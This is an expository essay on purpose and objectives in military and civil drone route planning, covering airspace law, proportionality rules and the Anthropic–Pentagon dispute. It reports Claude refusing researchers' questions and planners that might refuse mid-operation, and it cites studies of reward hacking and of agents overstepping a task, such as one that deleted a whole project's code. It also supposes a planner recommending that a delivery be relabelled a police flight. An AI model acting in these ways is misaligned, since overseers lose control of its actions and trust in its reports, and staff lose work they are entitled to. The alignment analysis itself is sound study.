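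For the ranking, an operator profile rates the importance of each of 11 criteria from "very low" to "very high". The criteria include time, cost, the number of drones and each of the four safety problems. The six test profiles include one for time, one for cost and one for risk. The simplest way to convert the ratings into weights is to score them from 1 for "very low" to 5 for "very high" and divide each score by the total.

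VIKOR, one of the 16 ranking methods compared, measures how far each plan falls short of the best value on a criterion, as a share of the range between best and worst. It combines the weighted total of these shortfalls with the largest single one. In the mapping example, ranking by the total alone puts two drones first if time and cost are equally important, three if time is rated "very high" and cost "medium", and one if cost is rated "very high" and time "low". The largest shortfall matters because including it lets a method choose plans that no weighted sum would rank first, such as sending the drone direct in the jet and drone example.

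When plans are measured against the range of values on the list, adding a plan that nobody would choose can change which of the others ranks first. For example, after adding a six-drone plan that takes 80 minutes and costs 8,000, the two-drone plan ranks first under the profile where the one-drone plan did before. Ramirez-Atencia and colleagues include a method designed to avoid such reversals by measuring plans against an ideal value that people set beforehand.

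Operators may not know exactly what they mean by "high", so six of the methods use fuzzy numbers, which treat "high" as a range from 0.55 to 0.85 with 0.70 as the most typical value. Expert operators judged the results for 12 simulated missions and generally gave the fuzzy methods better average scores. This shows that the fuzzy rankings agreed better with the experts' reading of a profile, but it does not show that the profile suited the mission. An operator who chooses "time" for a flight that should go unnoticed will get plans that are ranked well for that profile but unsuitable for the mission.

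The system finds near-duplicates by adding up the differences between two plans. A different drone for a task counts as 1, but a different speed and height on a leg counts as 0.1, because the Airbus experts considered it unimportant. If two plans are too similar, the system removes the lower-ranked one. It may therefore treat two plans that differ only in the drones' speed as duplicates, and the operator won't see the faster one if the profile gives time too little weight.

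### Risking some drones to protect another

The drones in these plans differ in cost and equipment, but the planner treats the safety of each the same way. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Path Planning for Heterogeneous UAVs in Contested Environments* (Stagg and Peterson, 2025), by contrast, the mission determines how much danger each drone may face. One high-priority drone has to reach a destination without being detected by radars at unknown positions. Several expendable, low-priority drones scout the area for it.

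The scouts use the direction and strength of the radars' signals to estimate each radar's position and power. Each scout flies to reduce uncertainty about the radars already found, look for others, and move towards the high-priority drone's destination. The high-priority drone instead looks for the fastest path that keeps its chance of detection below a limit. Its search starts from lines that run between the radars and pass closer to the weaker ones. The limit takes into account any remaining uncertainty about the radars' positions.

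Stagg and Peterson report that the method works in simulations. They simplify the problem by treating the area as flat and assuming that the scouts can always tell which radar a signal comes from. The scouts would also have nothing to measure from a radar that is switched off.

Whether scouts are worth sending depends on the high-priority drone's mission. Suppose three scouts each have a 30 per cent chance of being lost, and they lower the high-priority drone's chance of loss from 20 to 5 per cent. If losing a scout counts as 1 and losing the high-priority drone, including the failure of its mission, counts as *v*, sending the scouts adds an expected loss of 0.9 and prevents an expected loss of 0.15*v*. They are therefore worth sending if *v* is above 6. For the same aircraft, *v* might be well above 6 on the day before a river crossing and below 6 on a routine flight.

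The mission's purpose can also rule out scouts. Scouting takes time that a commander with a convoy half an hour away doesn't have. One of the scouts' aims also draws them towards the destination, so defenders who see them may guess where the main drone is going. That would defeat a mission meant to conceal an interest in the bridge.

### Optimization or learning

The planners above search for a new solution to each problem, the traditional approach in operations research. Reinforcement learning does most of the computation in advance. A program practises in a simulator, receives a reward for good results, and gradually learns which actions to take in which situations. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024), from the American research institution RAND, compared the two approaches on routes for a group of aircraft that has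 to enter enemy airspace.

Reinforcement learning typically performed worse than operations research, which doesn't surprise Scholl and colleagues because operations research specializes in well-defined problems. But operations research assumes that the situation stays the same, and a trained program can respond better when it changes. They therefore recommend reinforcement learning for threats that appear during a flight, where it can suggest a new route in seconds rather than minutes. Operators would review its suggestions and use the time gained to work out a better plan with their usual methods. At 480 knots, an aircraft covers 24 nautical miles in three minutes, so a mediocre route available immediately may well be better than an excellent one that arrives after the aircraft has passed its starting point.

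Even with learning, somebody has to translate the purpose into numbers by writing the reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) warn in an earlier RAND study, *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, that reward functions can drastically change a program's behaviour, often in unexpected ways, and must accurately reflect risk and intent. Scholl and colleagues add that people who don't know military planning may not recognize undesirable behaviour, and so can't write a suitable reward.

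A mistake in the reward may also be harder to correct than a mistake in a weight. Staff using an optimizer can change a weight or a limit and run it again, but the reward has already shaped how a trained program responds. If the purpose changes from warning a convoy to watching a bridge unnoticed, the program may need retraining, unless its developers trained it for both purposes and included an input that specifies the current one.

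## Laws and permissions that depend on what a flight is for

A staff can choose its own weights, deadlines and rewards, but some limits on a flight come from outside. Governments decide who may enter their airspace, the laws of war restrict attacks, and a company that supplies planning software may forbid some uses of it. Some of these limits are the same for every flight, but others depend on the flight's purpose and can't be entered into a planner until somebody has stated it.

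### Crossing another country

The Convention on International Civil Aviation, agreed in Chicago in 1944, applies only to civil aircraft. Under Article 3, aircraft in military, customs or police service are state aircraft and may not fly over or land in another country without its permission, whereas Article 5 gives civil aircraft on unscheduled flights a general right to pass (United Nations Treaty Series, 1948).

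The treaty gives little guidance on what counts as military service. ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994), by the staff of the United Nations agency for civil aviation, argues that the deciding factor is how people use an aircraft, and that its owner, markings and call sign matter only as evidence of that use. Earlier, in 1922, an advisory commission drew up nine rules to separate military aircraft from civil ones by technical features such as engine size, speed and load. Many civil aircraft met the criteria for military ones, and the rules fell out of use.

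Suppose a charity charters a crewed transport aircraft to carry blankets to a town 600 kilometres away, on the far side of a neighbouring country. The aircraft has a range of 800 kilometres, and the route around the neighbour is 900 kilometres long. As a civil flight, it can fly straight across the neighbour. If the army charters the same aircraft and crew the next day to carry soldiers, the flight probably counts as military. Unless the neighbour gives permission, the planner then has to delete every segment over that country, which leaves no route within range.

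The planner can delete the segments, but it can't determine which kind of flight this is. ICAO lists eleven factors, including the cargo, the passengers, the crew and the secrecy of the flight, and their weight varies from case to case. Governments disagree about the result. In 1985 American aircraft forced an EgyptAir flight to land in Sicily because it carried people believed to be connected with the hijacking of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. The pilot considered the plane a civil charter, but the US government called it a state aircraft, citing the "exclusive State purpose and function of the mission", the armed military personnel on board and the secrecy. Entering "civil" on a flight plan wouldn't settle such a dispute, because the country being overflown can make its own decision.

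A military drone is a state aircraft when it photographs a bridge, and probably also when it carries medicine. But permission to cross a border comes with terms, and a neighbouring country might allow a medical delivery but not photography. If the drone's purpose changes during the flight, somebody has to check that the permission still covers it before the planner sends the drone back through that country's airspace.

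### Weighing harm against advantage

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians. They must not launch the attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but its armed forces accept a rule against excessive harm.

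Suppose a military staff is considering an attack on a bridge that opposing troops are about to use. In this invented example, a planner estimates an average of three civilian casualties for an attack at noon and 0.2 for one at night. If both attacks would stop the troops equally well, the staff should choose the night attack. But if the troops will cross at dusk, a night attack comes too late, and the staff has to decide whether three civilian casualties would be excessive compared with the benefit of stopping the crossing.

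A planner can help with the first part of this. Given data on where people are likely to be, it can estimate the harm from each plan and find the least harmful one. People have to judge whether the bridge is a lawful target, how much stopping the crossing is worth, and whether the harm is excessive. The treaty gives no fixed ratio for weighing casualties against advantage. A staff could put one into a weighted sum, but they would be deciding in advance about situations they haven't seen.

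A fixed limit has the same problem. Suppose the staff allow plans with at most one expected casualty, and the troops then turn back. The attack would now bring little advantage, so even 0.2 expected casualties may be excessive. Article 57 requires those in charge to cancel or suspend an attack once this becomes apparent, but the night plan still meets the planner's limit, which suited only the attack's original purpose.

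American policy on autonomy in weapons also leaves this judgement to people. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the current directive, DODD 3000.09, which the Department of Defense last updated in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and a semi-autonomous system as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. All systems must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

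Somebody must judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and whether that use complies with the law of war, but the weapon may then operate without a person approving every strike. A program that only chooses between a valley and a mountain pass isn't selecting a target. If it could also switch to a second target when it found no route to the first, and the weapon then attacked without further human intervention, the system would fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. The operator's judgement about why to attack the first target might not apply to the second.

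The directive is the department's own policy. Congress requires the department to report any change to it within 30 days and explain the reasons, but as of April 2026 Congress had not written the directive's requirements into law.

### Writing rules into the planner

Rules that don't require such weighing are easier to automate. In *Hybrid Many-Objective Optimization in Probabilistic Mission Design*, Kohaut, Hohmann and colleagues (2025) plan civilian drone flights over Paris with five objectives: noise, radio disturbance, risk of injury, energy use and compliance with airspace rules. The first four often favour different paths. Noise matters least above roads, where traffic drowns out the drone, while the risk of injury is lowest when flying low over buildings and water. The radio signal is best near a mobile phone mast, and a straight path uses the least energy.

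The rules form a short logic program. A drone must always stay more than 200 metres from government offices and embassies. For a pilot with an "expanded" licence, that is the only rule. A pilot with a "standard" licence must also keep the drone over a park, within 30 metres of a primary road or within 15 metres of a secondary one. At higher altitudes, the drone may also fly within 20 metres of a building or, by day, between 50 and 150 metres from a stadium.

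Because the map may be slightly wrong, the program makes 50 copies with the features shifted at random, typically by a few metres. From these it estimates the probability of each fact that the rules depend on. The probability of compliance at a position *x* is then

*P*(rules met at *x*) = Σ Π *P*(fact at *x*)

The formula multiplies the probabilities of all the facts in each way of meeting the rules, then adds the products. Suppose that at some point the drone has a 0.9 chance of being far enough from an embassy and a 0.6 chance of being close enough to a primary road, with no park, building or other road nearby. If the two are independent, the probability of compliance is 0.54 with a standard licence and 0.9 with an expanded one.

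Such rules are easy to get wrong. The printed program applies the widest set of permissions below 300 metres, so a drone at 50 metres would also get the permissions meant for greater heights. The maps in the paper do change with height, so Kohaut and colleagues presumably ran a version that separates the height bands correctly.

The planner first runs Dijkstra's algorithm on several weighted sums of the objectives. It then smooths the resulting paths and uses an evolutionary algorithm to find non-dominated ones. At this stage it can accept less compliance in return for, say, less energy. A separate step, called clearance, then turns compliance into a limit. It averages the probability of compliance over a path's *N* waypoints,

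*C* = (1/*N*) Σ *P*(rules met at waypoint *i*)

and clears the path if *C* is above a chosen threshold.

An average can hide a short but serious violation. The waypoints are 5 metres apart, so a one-kilometre path has about 200. If 190 of them certainly comply and 10 certainly don't, *C* is 0.95, although the drone will fly some 50 metres through forbidden airspace. That may be tolerable next to a park but not next to an embassy. Requiring a minimum probability at every waypoint would rule out such a path.

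Kohaut and colleagues divided a 13 by 13 kilometre area into one-kilometre squares and planned two flights across each. To compare the licences, they plotted the share of paths cleared at each threshold and measured the area above the curve. That area equals one minus the average value of *C*, so lower is better.

| Paths chosen for | Standard licence | Expanded licence |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of injury | 0.799 | 0.108 |
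| Low noise | 0.188 | 0.056 |
| Low radio disturbance | 0.784 | 0.112 |
| Low energy use | 0.791 | 0.112 |
| Compliance | 0.213 | 0.037 |
| A balance of all five | 0.384 | 0.075 |

The expanded licence reduces the figure by about 80 per cent for the balanced paths, and it makes even more difference to an operator who wants to save energy. The low-energy paths mostly break the rules under a standard licence, but under an expanded one they comply better than the balanced paths do under a standard one. Quiet paths comply well under both, probably because they follow the roads where the standard licence allows flying.

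These are simplified rules that Kohaut and colleagues wrote for the test, not French law. The evolutionary search is also too slow to replan in flight, so they suggest preparing a network of paths beforehand.

If the program refuses clearance, it can try other settings, such as a different licence or time of day, and recommend the one with the highest *C*. The flight's purpose isn't one of these settings, but a programmer could add it, for example to let police drones fly where delivery drones may not. The program would then have to treat the purpose as fixed. Otherwise it might recommend calling a delivery a police flight to clear more paths.

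### What suppliers allow

Suppliers of AI models can also limit how their models are used. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the language model Claude, and the US Department of Defense went to court over such limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic lists operational planning among Claude's military uses.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

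The purpose of a flight determines whether the first of these restrictions applies. A program that plans a route over an American town does the same calculation whether the drone will search for a missing child or film every resident. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts or technically block a use, so the terms work only if the department's staff know the purpose and respect the contract. If a clause allowed all lawful uses, somebody would still need to know the purpose, because it can determine whether a flight is lawful. The two sides disagree about who should decide which lawful purposes are acceptable.

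Anthropic's reasons were that Claude can't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law doesn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes a February statement in which Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

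The government also worried about delays and refusals during operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions. But if an exception did require a call, approval could easily come too late for an aircraft that needs a new route within seconds.

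In March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The California court ruled against the first designation on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, although the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first statute covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person".

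Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court considered it reasonable to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic later resolved such problems. The dissenting judge thought that the second statute, too, required malicious intent. Planning staff can read contract terms before a flight, but they may not discover that a language model will refuse a request until they make it, a problem that doesn't arise with Dijkstra's algorithm.

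The department has since stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson said in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

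That day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's general usage policy forbids designing weapons, but in the negotiations the company had narrowed its restrictions to the two in the court record. Those two would allow military staff to use Claude to plan a route for a crewed strike aircraft, but a ban on battlefield management might not.

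## Whether the planner needs to be told the purpose

Overflight permissions and contract terms work only if somebody knows what a flight is for. That person can be a staff officer who turns the purpose into an objective and limits, and gives the planner only those. This is enough if the objective and limits still represent the purpose well enough once the drone is in the air.

### Why the objective and limits might be enough

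Let *U*(*x*, *s*) be how good the operator would consider plan *x* in situation *s*, and let *f*(*x*, *s*) be the planner's score for it, with every plan that breaks a limit scored below every plan that doesn't. Suppose that for all plans *x* and *y* and every situation *s*,

*f*(*x*, *s*) > *f*(*y*, *s*) exactly when *U*(*x*, *s*) > *U*(*y*, *s*)

If the score ranks plans as the operator would, the plan with the highest score is the one the operator would like best, and telling the planner the mission's purpose can't improve the choice.

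The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject the premise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, accept that better optimization helps people if the objective represents their goals completely, but they consider a complete specification impractical, if not impossible. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a misspecified objective as one that doesn't rank results in the same order as the true objective.

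A planner can sometimes solve a small problem without being told the purpose. If the commander wants the lowest chance of detection within 75 minutes, the planner can use that instruction to select the drone on the direct route, and explaining the purpose would add nothing as long as the situation stays the same. It is much harder to write an objective that ranks the plans correctly in every situation.

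The corresponding ideal between people is what economists call a complete contingent contract, which specifies an agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that such contracts are routinely impossible because people can't think of every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. Even an order that looks complete, such as 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves unstated that the buyer doesn't intend to pay for rotten peas.

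Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. Somebody paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Commander's intent helps soldiers fill similar gaps in their orders. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

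*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also suggests that even one person rarely has a coherent ranking of preferences for an objective to match. A commander may prefer speed on one map and concealment on a nearly identical one. Stating the purpose would give the staff a reason to choose one over the other, though it wouldn't remove the inconsistency.

### Situations nobody foresaw

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to deal with gaps in an objective without stating the purpose. In its example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes the objective with only grass and dirt in mind, but the robot later encounters lava. Since the objective contains no penalty for lava, a robot that follows it literally may drive in.

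Their method treats the stated objective as evidence of what the designer wanted. It assumes that

*P*(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*)

where *V* is the true value of the behaviour that the stated objective produces in the environment the designer had in mind, and *β* measures how good she is at choosing objectives. Without lava on the map, an objective that ignores lava and one that penalizes it produce the same routes. Her choice of the first is therefore no evidence against the second. The robot treats the penalty as unknown and chooses a route that does well even under the worst plausible objective.

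Suppose the drone's objective is to reach the bridge quickly, and smoke from a forest fire has filled the pass. The route over the pass takes 13 minutes and the route through the valley takes 19. If the right penalty for smoke could be anything from 0 to 20 minutes, the pass could score as badly as 33 minutes, so a planner that guards against the worst case chooses the valley. That is sensible for a routine flight, but if a convoy will reach the bridge in 15 minutes, the drone will arrive too late to be useful, and the smoke over the pass might even have hidden it.

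Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. In simulations where lava covered 5 per cent of the test map, their robot entered it less often than one with a literal planner did. The method worked less well when software first sorted each square into a known type of terrain, because the sorting made the designer's objective more complicated than the weighted sums of raw sensor readings that the method looks for. The researchers expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important.

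*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a more recent method, which trains a program against a set of plausible objectives that correlate well enough with the true one. This protects against more kinds of mistake, but somebody still has to decide which objectives are plausible, and knowing the purpose helps them do that.

### Limits that conflict

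Some planners reject every plan that breaks a limit. The planner in *Extending QGroundControl for Automated Mission Planning of UAVs* (2024) does this with maximums for finishing time, cost, flight time, fuel and distance. If no plan meets them all, one of the limits has to be relaxed.

Software can show which limits conflict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system that finds the smallest sets of goals that no plan can satisfy together, and the smallest sets that people could give up to make the rest achievable. Suppose the staff choosing between the jet and the drone want arrival within 60 minutes, at most a 30 per cent chance of detection and at least 10 minutes of imaging. Only the jet arrives in time, and it fails both other limits. The drone on the direct route meets both but takes 70 minutes to arrive. The staff can give up either the deadline or both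 of the other limits. They can't choose well between these options without knowing the mission's purpose.

People can also state in advance which parts of a task the planner may change or drop. In *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025), the user attaches a penalty to each acceptable change. A shopper who can't get both bread and ice cream at the supermarket might accept bread from a bakery for a penalty of 5, ice cream from another shop for 7, or no ice cream for 12. The planner can then choose among these without being told why the shopper wants ice cream. But if the ice cream was for a party that has been cancelled, the penalty of 12 for leaving it out is far too high, and the planner can't detect this from the penalties.

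### When the measure and the aim diverge

It is easier to count photographs of the bridge than to measure how well they show whether trucks can cross it, so a planner is likely to be given an objective based on photographs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when resources are limited and an objective includes only some of the things people care about, everything it omits ends up at its minimum if the optimization settles on a final state. This happens because the optimizer keeps giving up what the objective omits as long as it can get more of what the objective includes. A drone that earns points only for photographs will therefore use all its spare time to take them and none to stay out of sight.

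They also show when the overall loss can become arbitrarily large. Roughly, this happens if the omitted things can fall far enough, and if nothing people care about can rise or fall without limit while their overall satisfaction stays above a given level. One flight has limited fuel and time, which limits the damage, but the planner still neglects whatever the staff left out.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines a different mistake, which is to reward a means to the goal as if it were part of the goal. In its example, a robot waits a long time in a neutral state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per time step, and then reaches a goal with a large reward before returning to the neutral state. Suppose the wait averages 100 time steps and the reward at the goal is 20. A robot that keeps returning to the goal earns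 an average of 19 points every 102 time steps, or about 0.19 per time step.

Now suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 because the robot has to pass through it. Staying there scores 1 per step, while continuing to the goal scores only about 0.21. The robot therefore stays and loses 1 point per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result. Similarly, a planner that rewards photographs may keep a drone over the bridge instead of sending it somewhere it can transmit them. The problem is this severe only if the robot can repeat the intermediate step easily but can't reach the goal often.

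Better measures can reduce these problems even if the planner isn't told the purpose. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) recommends combining several measures, so that a program can score well on all of them only by doing roughly what people want. For example, the staff could count a photograph only if it shows the piers and reaches headquarters. Economists also suggest weakening the reward for whatever is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the argument that teachers should be paid a fixed salary because pay based on test scores encourages them to teach to the test. Similarly, the planner could stop earning points after the tenth photograph.

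The opposite approach is to reward the planner for the final result. Economists have found that when a contract can't cover the agent's most important decisions, it may be best to "sell the firm to the agent", who then keeps all the profit and so has a reason to make those decisions well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that for a machine, this would mean giving it the true human utility function. In the bridge example, the planner would earn points when the commander learned whether trucks could cross, however that happened.

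### Means outside the planner's options

Marklund and colleagues use a choice between vegetables and ice cream to show why an assistant should distinguish means from ends. When Alice chooses vegetables, the assistant can't tell from that choice alone whether she enjoys them or is eating them for her health. If she enjoys them, it should cook them more often. If she chose them for her health and would rather have ice cream, it should look for healthier ice cream.

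Similarly, a commander who wants to know whether trucks can cross the bridge may not need a flight, because an engineer who inspected it last week could perhaps answer by telephone. But a planner that can only return routes can't phone the engineer, even if it is given the purpose. The purpose helps only if the software can use other means, such as the microphones that could replace a drone near a border, or can at least tell people that a flight may be unnecessary. Otherwise the staff have to consider alternatives before they request a route.

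### A purpose already achieved

Suppose the drone takes the quicker route to the bridge with 30 units of fuel. As it reaches the pass, a patrol reports that loaded trucks have just crossed the bridge. The commander wanted to know whether the bridge could carry trucks, and the report answers that.

If each segment is equally risky in both directions, the drone has a 97 per cent chance of getting home if it turns back at the pass (0.98 × 0.99). If it continues, it has to fly the dangerous stretch between the pass and the bridge twice, because returning through the valley would bring its total fuel use to 31 units. Its chance of getting home is then 79 per cent (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99).

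A planner whose only objective is to photograph the bridge keeps the drone on its route, because the report doesn't change the bridge's position or the risk of any segment, and the drone still hasn't taken the photograph. Searching again would produce the same route, since the objective and limits are the same.

Turning back might be wrong. The patrol may have misjudged how heavy the trucks were, and the trucks may have widened a crack as they crossed. If the staff are now 95 per cent sure that the bridge will hold, a photograph has much less information value than before, but a commander with 40 trucks to send might still want it. Nobody can weigh its value against the risk to the drone without knowing what the photograph is for.

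*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) builds such a check into a planner for simulated vehicles. Each goal has one condition for success and another for having become unachievable. If either becomes true, the program drops the goal, even mid-plan. An earlier design, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), similarly cancels all of a goal's subgoals once the goal succeeds or fails.

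In the bridge example, whether the drone turns back depends on how the staff write the first condition. If they write "a photograph of the bridge exists", the drone still flies on. It turns back if they instead state the purpose, "headquarters knows whether the bridge can carry trucks", and there is a way to feed radio reports into the program.

The program can also derive new goals from a broader objective, using rules that break large tasks into smaller ones. In one test, a boat had to rescue 18 people from the shores of nine islands, two at a time, while waves could knock passengers overboard. Only one of the two versions of the program went back to search for missing passengers. With unlimited time and waves on at least 10 per cent of the map, that version saved many more people but took longer. With a limit of 1,000 time steps, it had a small advantage only in the roughest conditions.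 Even in this test, the designers had foreseen that passengers might fall overboard and had written a rule for it.

*Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) criticizes methods that require people to list all acceptable goals in advance. It describes an alternative that creates a new goal during the mission, based on how close it is to the original, how well it fits the actions already taken, and how much effort it would take to achieve. But the closest goal may not be useful. If the drone can't photograph the whole bridge, the closest substitute may be a photograph of the near half, which is no use if the damaged pier is on the far side.

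### Reasons to withhold the purpose

A planner that is given the mission's purpose may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a patrol reports that its trucks crossed a bridge two kilometres downstream of the one a drone was sent to photograph, and the software confuses the two. The drone turns back, and the commander has no photograph and still doesn't know whether trucks can cross the bridge. A planner given only the task would have carried on and taken the photograph.

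AI agents already make errors of this kind. In an example from *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), a user asks an agent to "handle" some payment requests, and it pays them, although the user might have wanted to reject them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of failures. The language model was a cause in 168 of them, including 76 in which it pursued the wrong goal and 50 in which it went beyond the scope of the task. One agent was supposed to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. These reports show how much harm a misreading can do when an agent is able to act on it, though not how often agents get things right.

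Telling a planner the purpose also gives it more freedom to choose its methods. If the purpose is to keep people on the far bank from noticing an interest in the bridge, a planner in charge of several drones might send some to other bridges as decoys. That could work well, but it might alarm several villages, and nobody approved it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) generalise this worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study fixed objectives that judge only outcomes, not how an agent brings them about. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any such objective causes a catastrophe, unless the designer provides an impractical amount of information about what people want. A message of *k* bits can distinguish at most 2ᵏ objectives, and human preferences are too varied to capture in any message a designer could realistically write. Random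 or simple behaviour is safe under the same assumptions, because causing a catastrophe takes skill.

This result concerns agents far more capable than a program that chooses between a valley and a mountain pass. Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can both prevent catastrophe and produce valuable results. A planner that can only return routes is limited in this way. The argument against giving software a broad purpose is therefore stronger for software that controls many kinds of action than for a route planner.

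Other people may also rely on the flight. A second unit may be waiting for the same photograph, and it won't get it if the drone turns back because the first unit already has its answer. Air traffic staff can also plan more easily around a drone that follows its route than one that may change or abandon its mission partway.

Every system that stores a secret purpose is another place where an opponent might find it. If five drones store the purpose and the opponent has an independent 5 per cent chance of obtaining each one, its chance of obtaining at least one is 23 per cent. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people sometimes leave a contingency out of a contract because mentioning it would reveal private information. The staff could keep the purpose on a computer at headquarters and send the drone only waypoints, but the drone would then benefit from the purpose only while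 its radio link worked.

### Contingency plans and fixed limits

Staff who don't want to tell the planner the purpose can prepare for changes themselves. The instruction "if a patrol reports trucks on the bridge, return to base" would have turned the drone back just as well, and the staff could have checked it before take-off. But it also gives a strong hint about the purpose to anyone who finds it on a captured drone.

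The number of contingency plans also grows quickly. Ten circumstances that may or may not occur have 1,024 possible combinations. The staff can also plan only for circumstances they think of, and language models may not be much help in identifying others yet. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested the models as negotiators of incomplete contracts and found that they left out contingencies they could easily have expressed.

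Fixed limits restrict what the planner can do if it misunderstands. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that software may take on its own authority. At the edge of the envelope the software must ask first, and outside it the software must refuse or refer the decision to people. Often the software can only estimate the probability that an action is inside the envelope, and more serious actions require a higher probability. The staff might let a drone turn for home if its orders are 70 per cent likely to allow this, but require 99 per cent before it crosses a border.

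Such limits are useful whether or not the planner has been told the purpose. They don't solve the problem at the pass, though, because the aircraft could fly on to photograph the bridge without breaking any of them.

### When to ask the operator

The planner could also start without being told the purpose and ask the operator about it only when it matters. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces this old idea in software design to principles by Horvitz, who recommended using dialogue to resolve important uncertainties about a user's goals while considering the burden of that dialogue.

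Suppose the photograph has two possible purposes. Either the commander wants to know whether trucks can cross, in which case the drone should now turn back, or engineers need a record of the damage, in which case it should continue. The planner estimates a probability of 0.7 for the first. If a wrong guess costs 10 and a right one costs nothing, acting on the likelier purpose costs 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average. A question that costs 2 and gets a correct answer is therefore worth asking. In general, if the likelier purpose has probability *p*, a wrong guess costs *L* and a question costs *c*, the planner should ask when

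*c* < (1 − *p*) × *L*

With these costs, it should ask as long as *p* is below 0.8.

If the two mistakes aren't equally bad, the planner should compare the expected losses of the actions instead of assuming the more likely purpose. Suppose turning back wrongly means a loss of 30, because the engineers can't get another flight, and flying on wrongly means a loss of 5. The expected loss is then 9 for turning back (0.3 × 30) and 3.5 for flying on (0.7 × 5). Without an answer, the drone should fly on, even though the purpose that favours doing so is less likely. Asking is worthwhile only if the loss from asking is less than 3.5.

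*Value of Information* (2026) states the rule for any number of purposes, actions and answers. The net value of a question is

Σ *P*(answer) × (best expected result after that answer) − (best expected result now) − *c*

and the program asks the question with the highest net value, provided that it is above zero. If every possible purpose calls for the same plan, the first two terms are equal and asking is pointless, however uncertain the planner is. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) makes a related prediction about communication in general, which is that uncertainty should lead to questions mainly when mistakes are costly.

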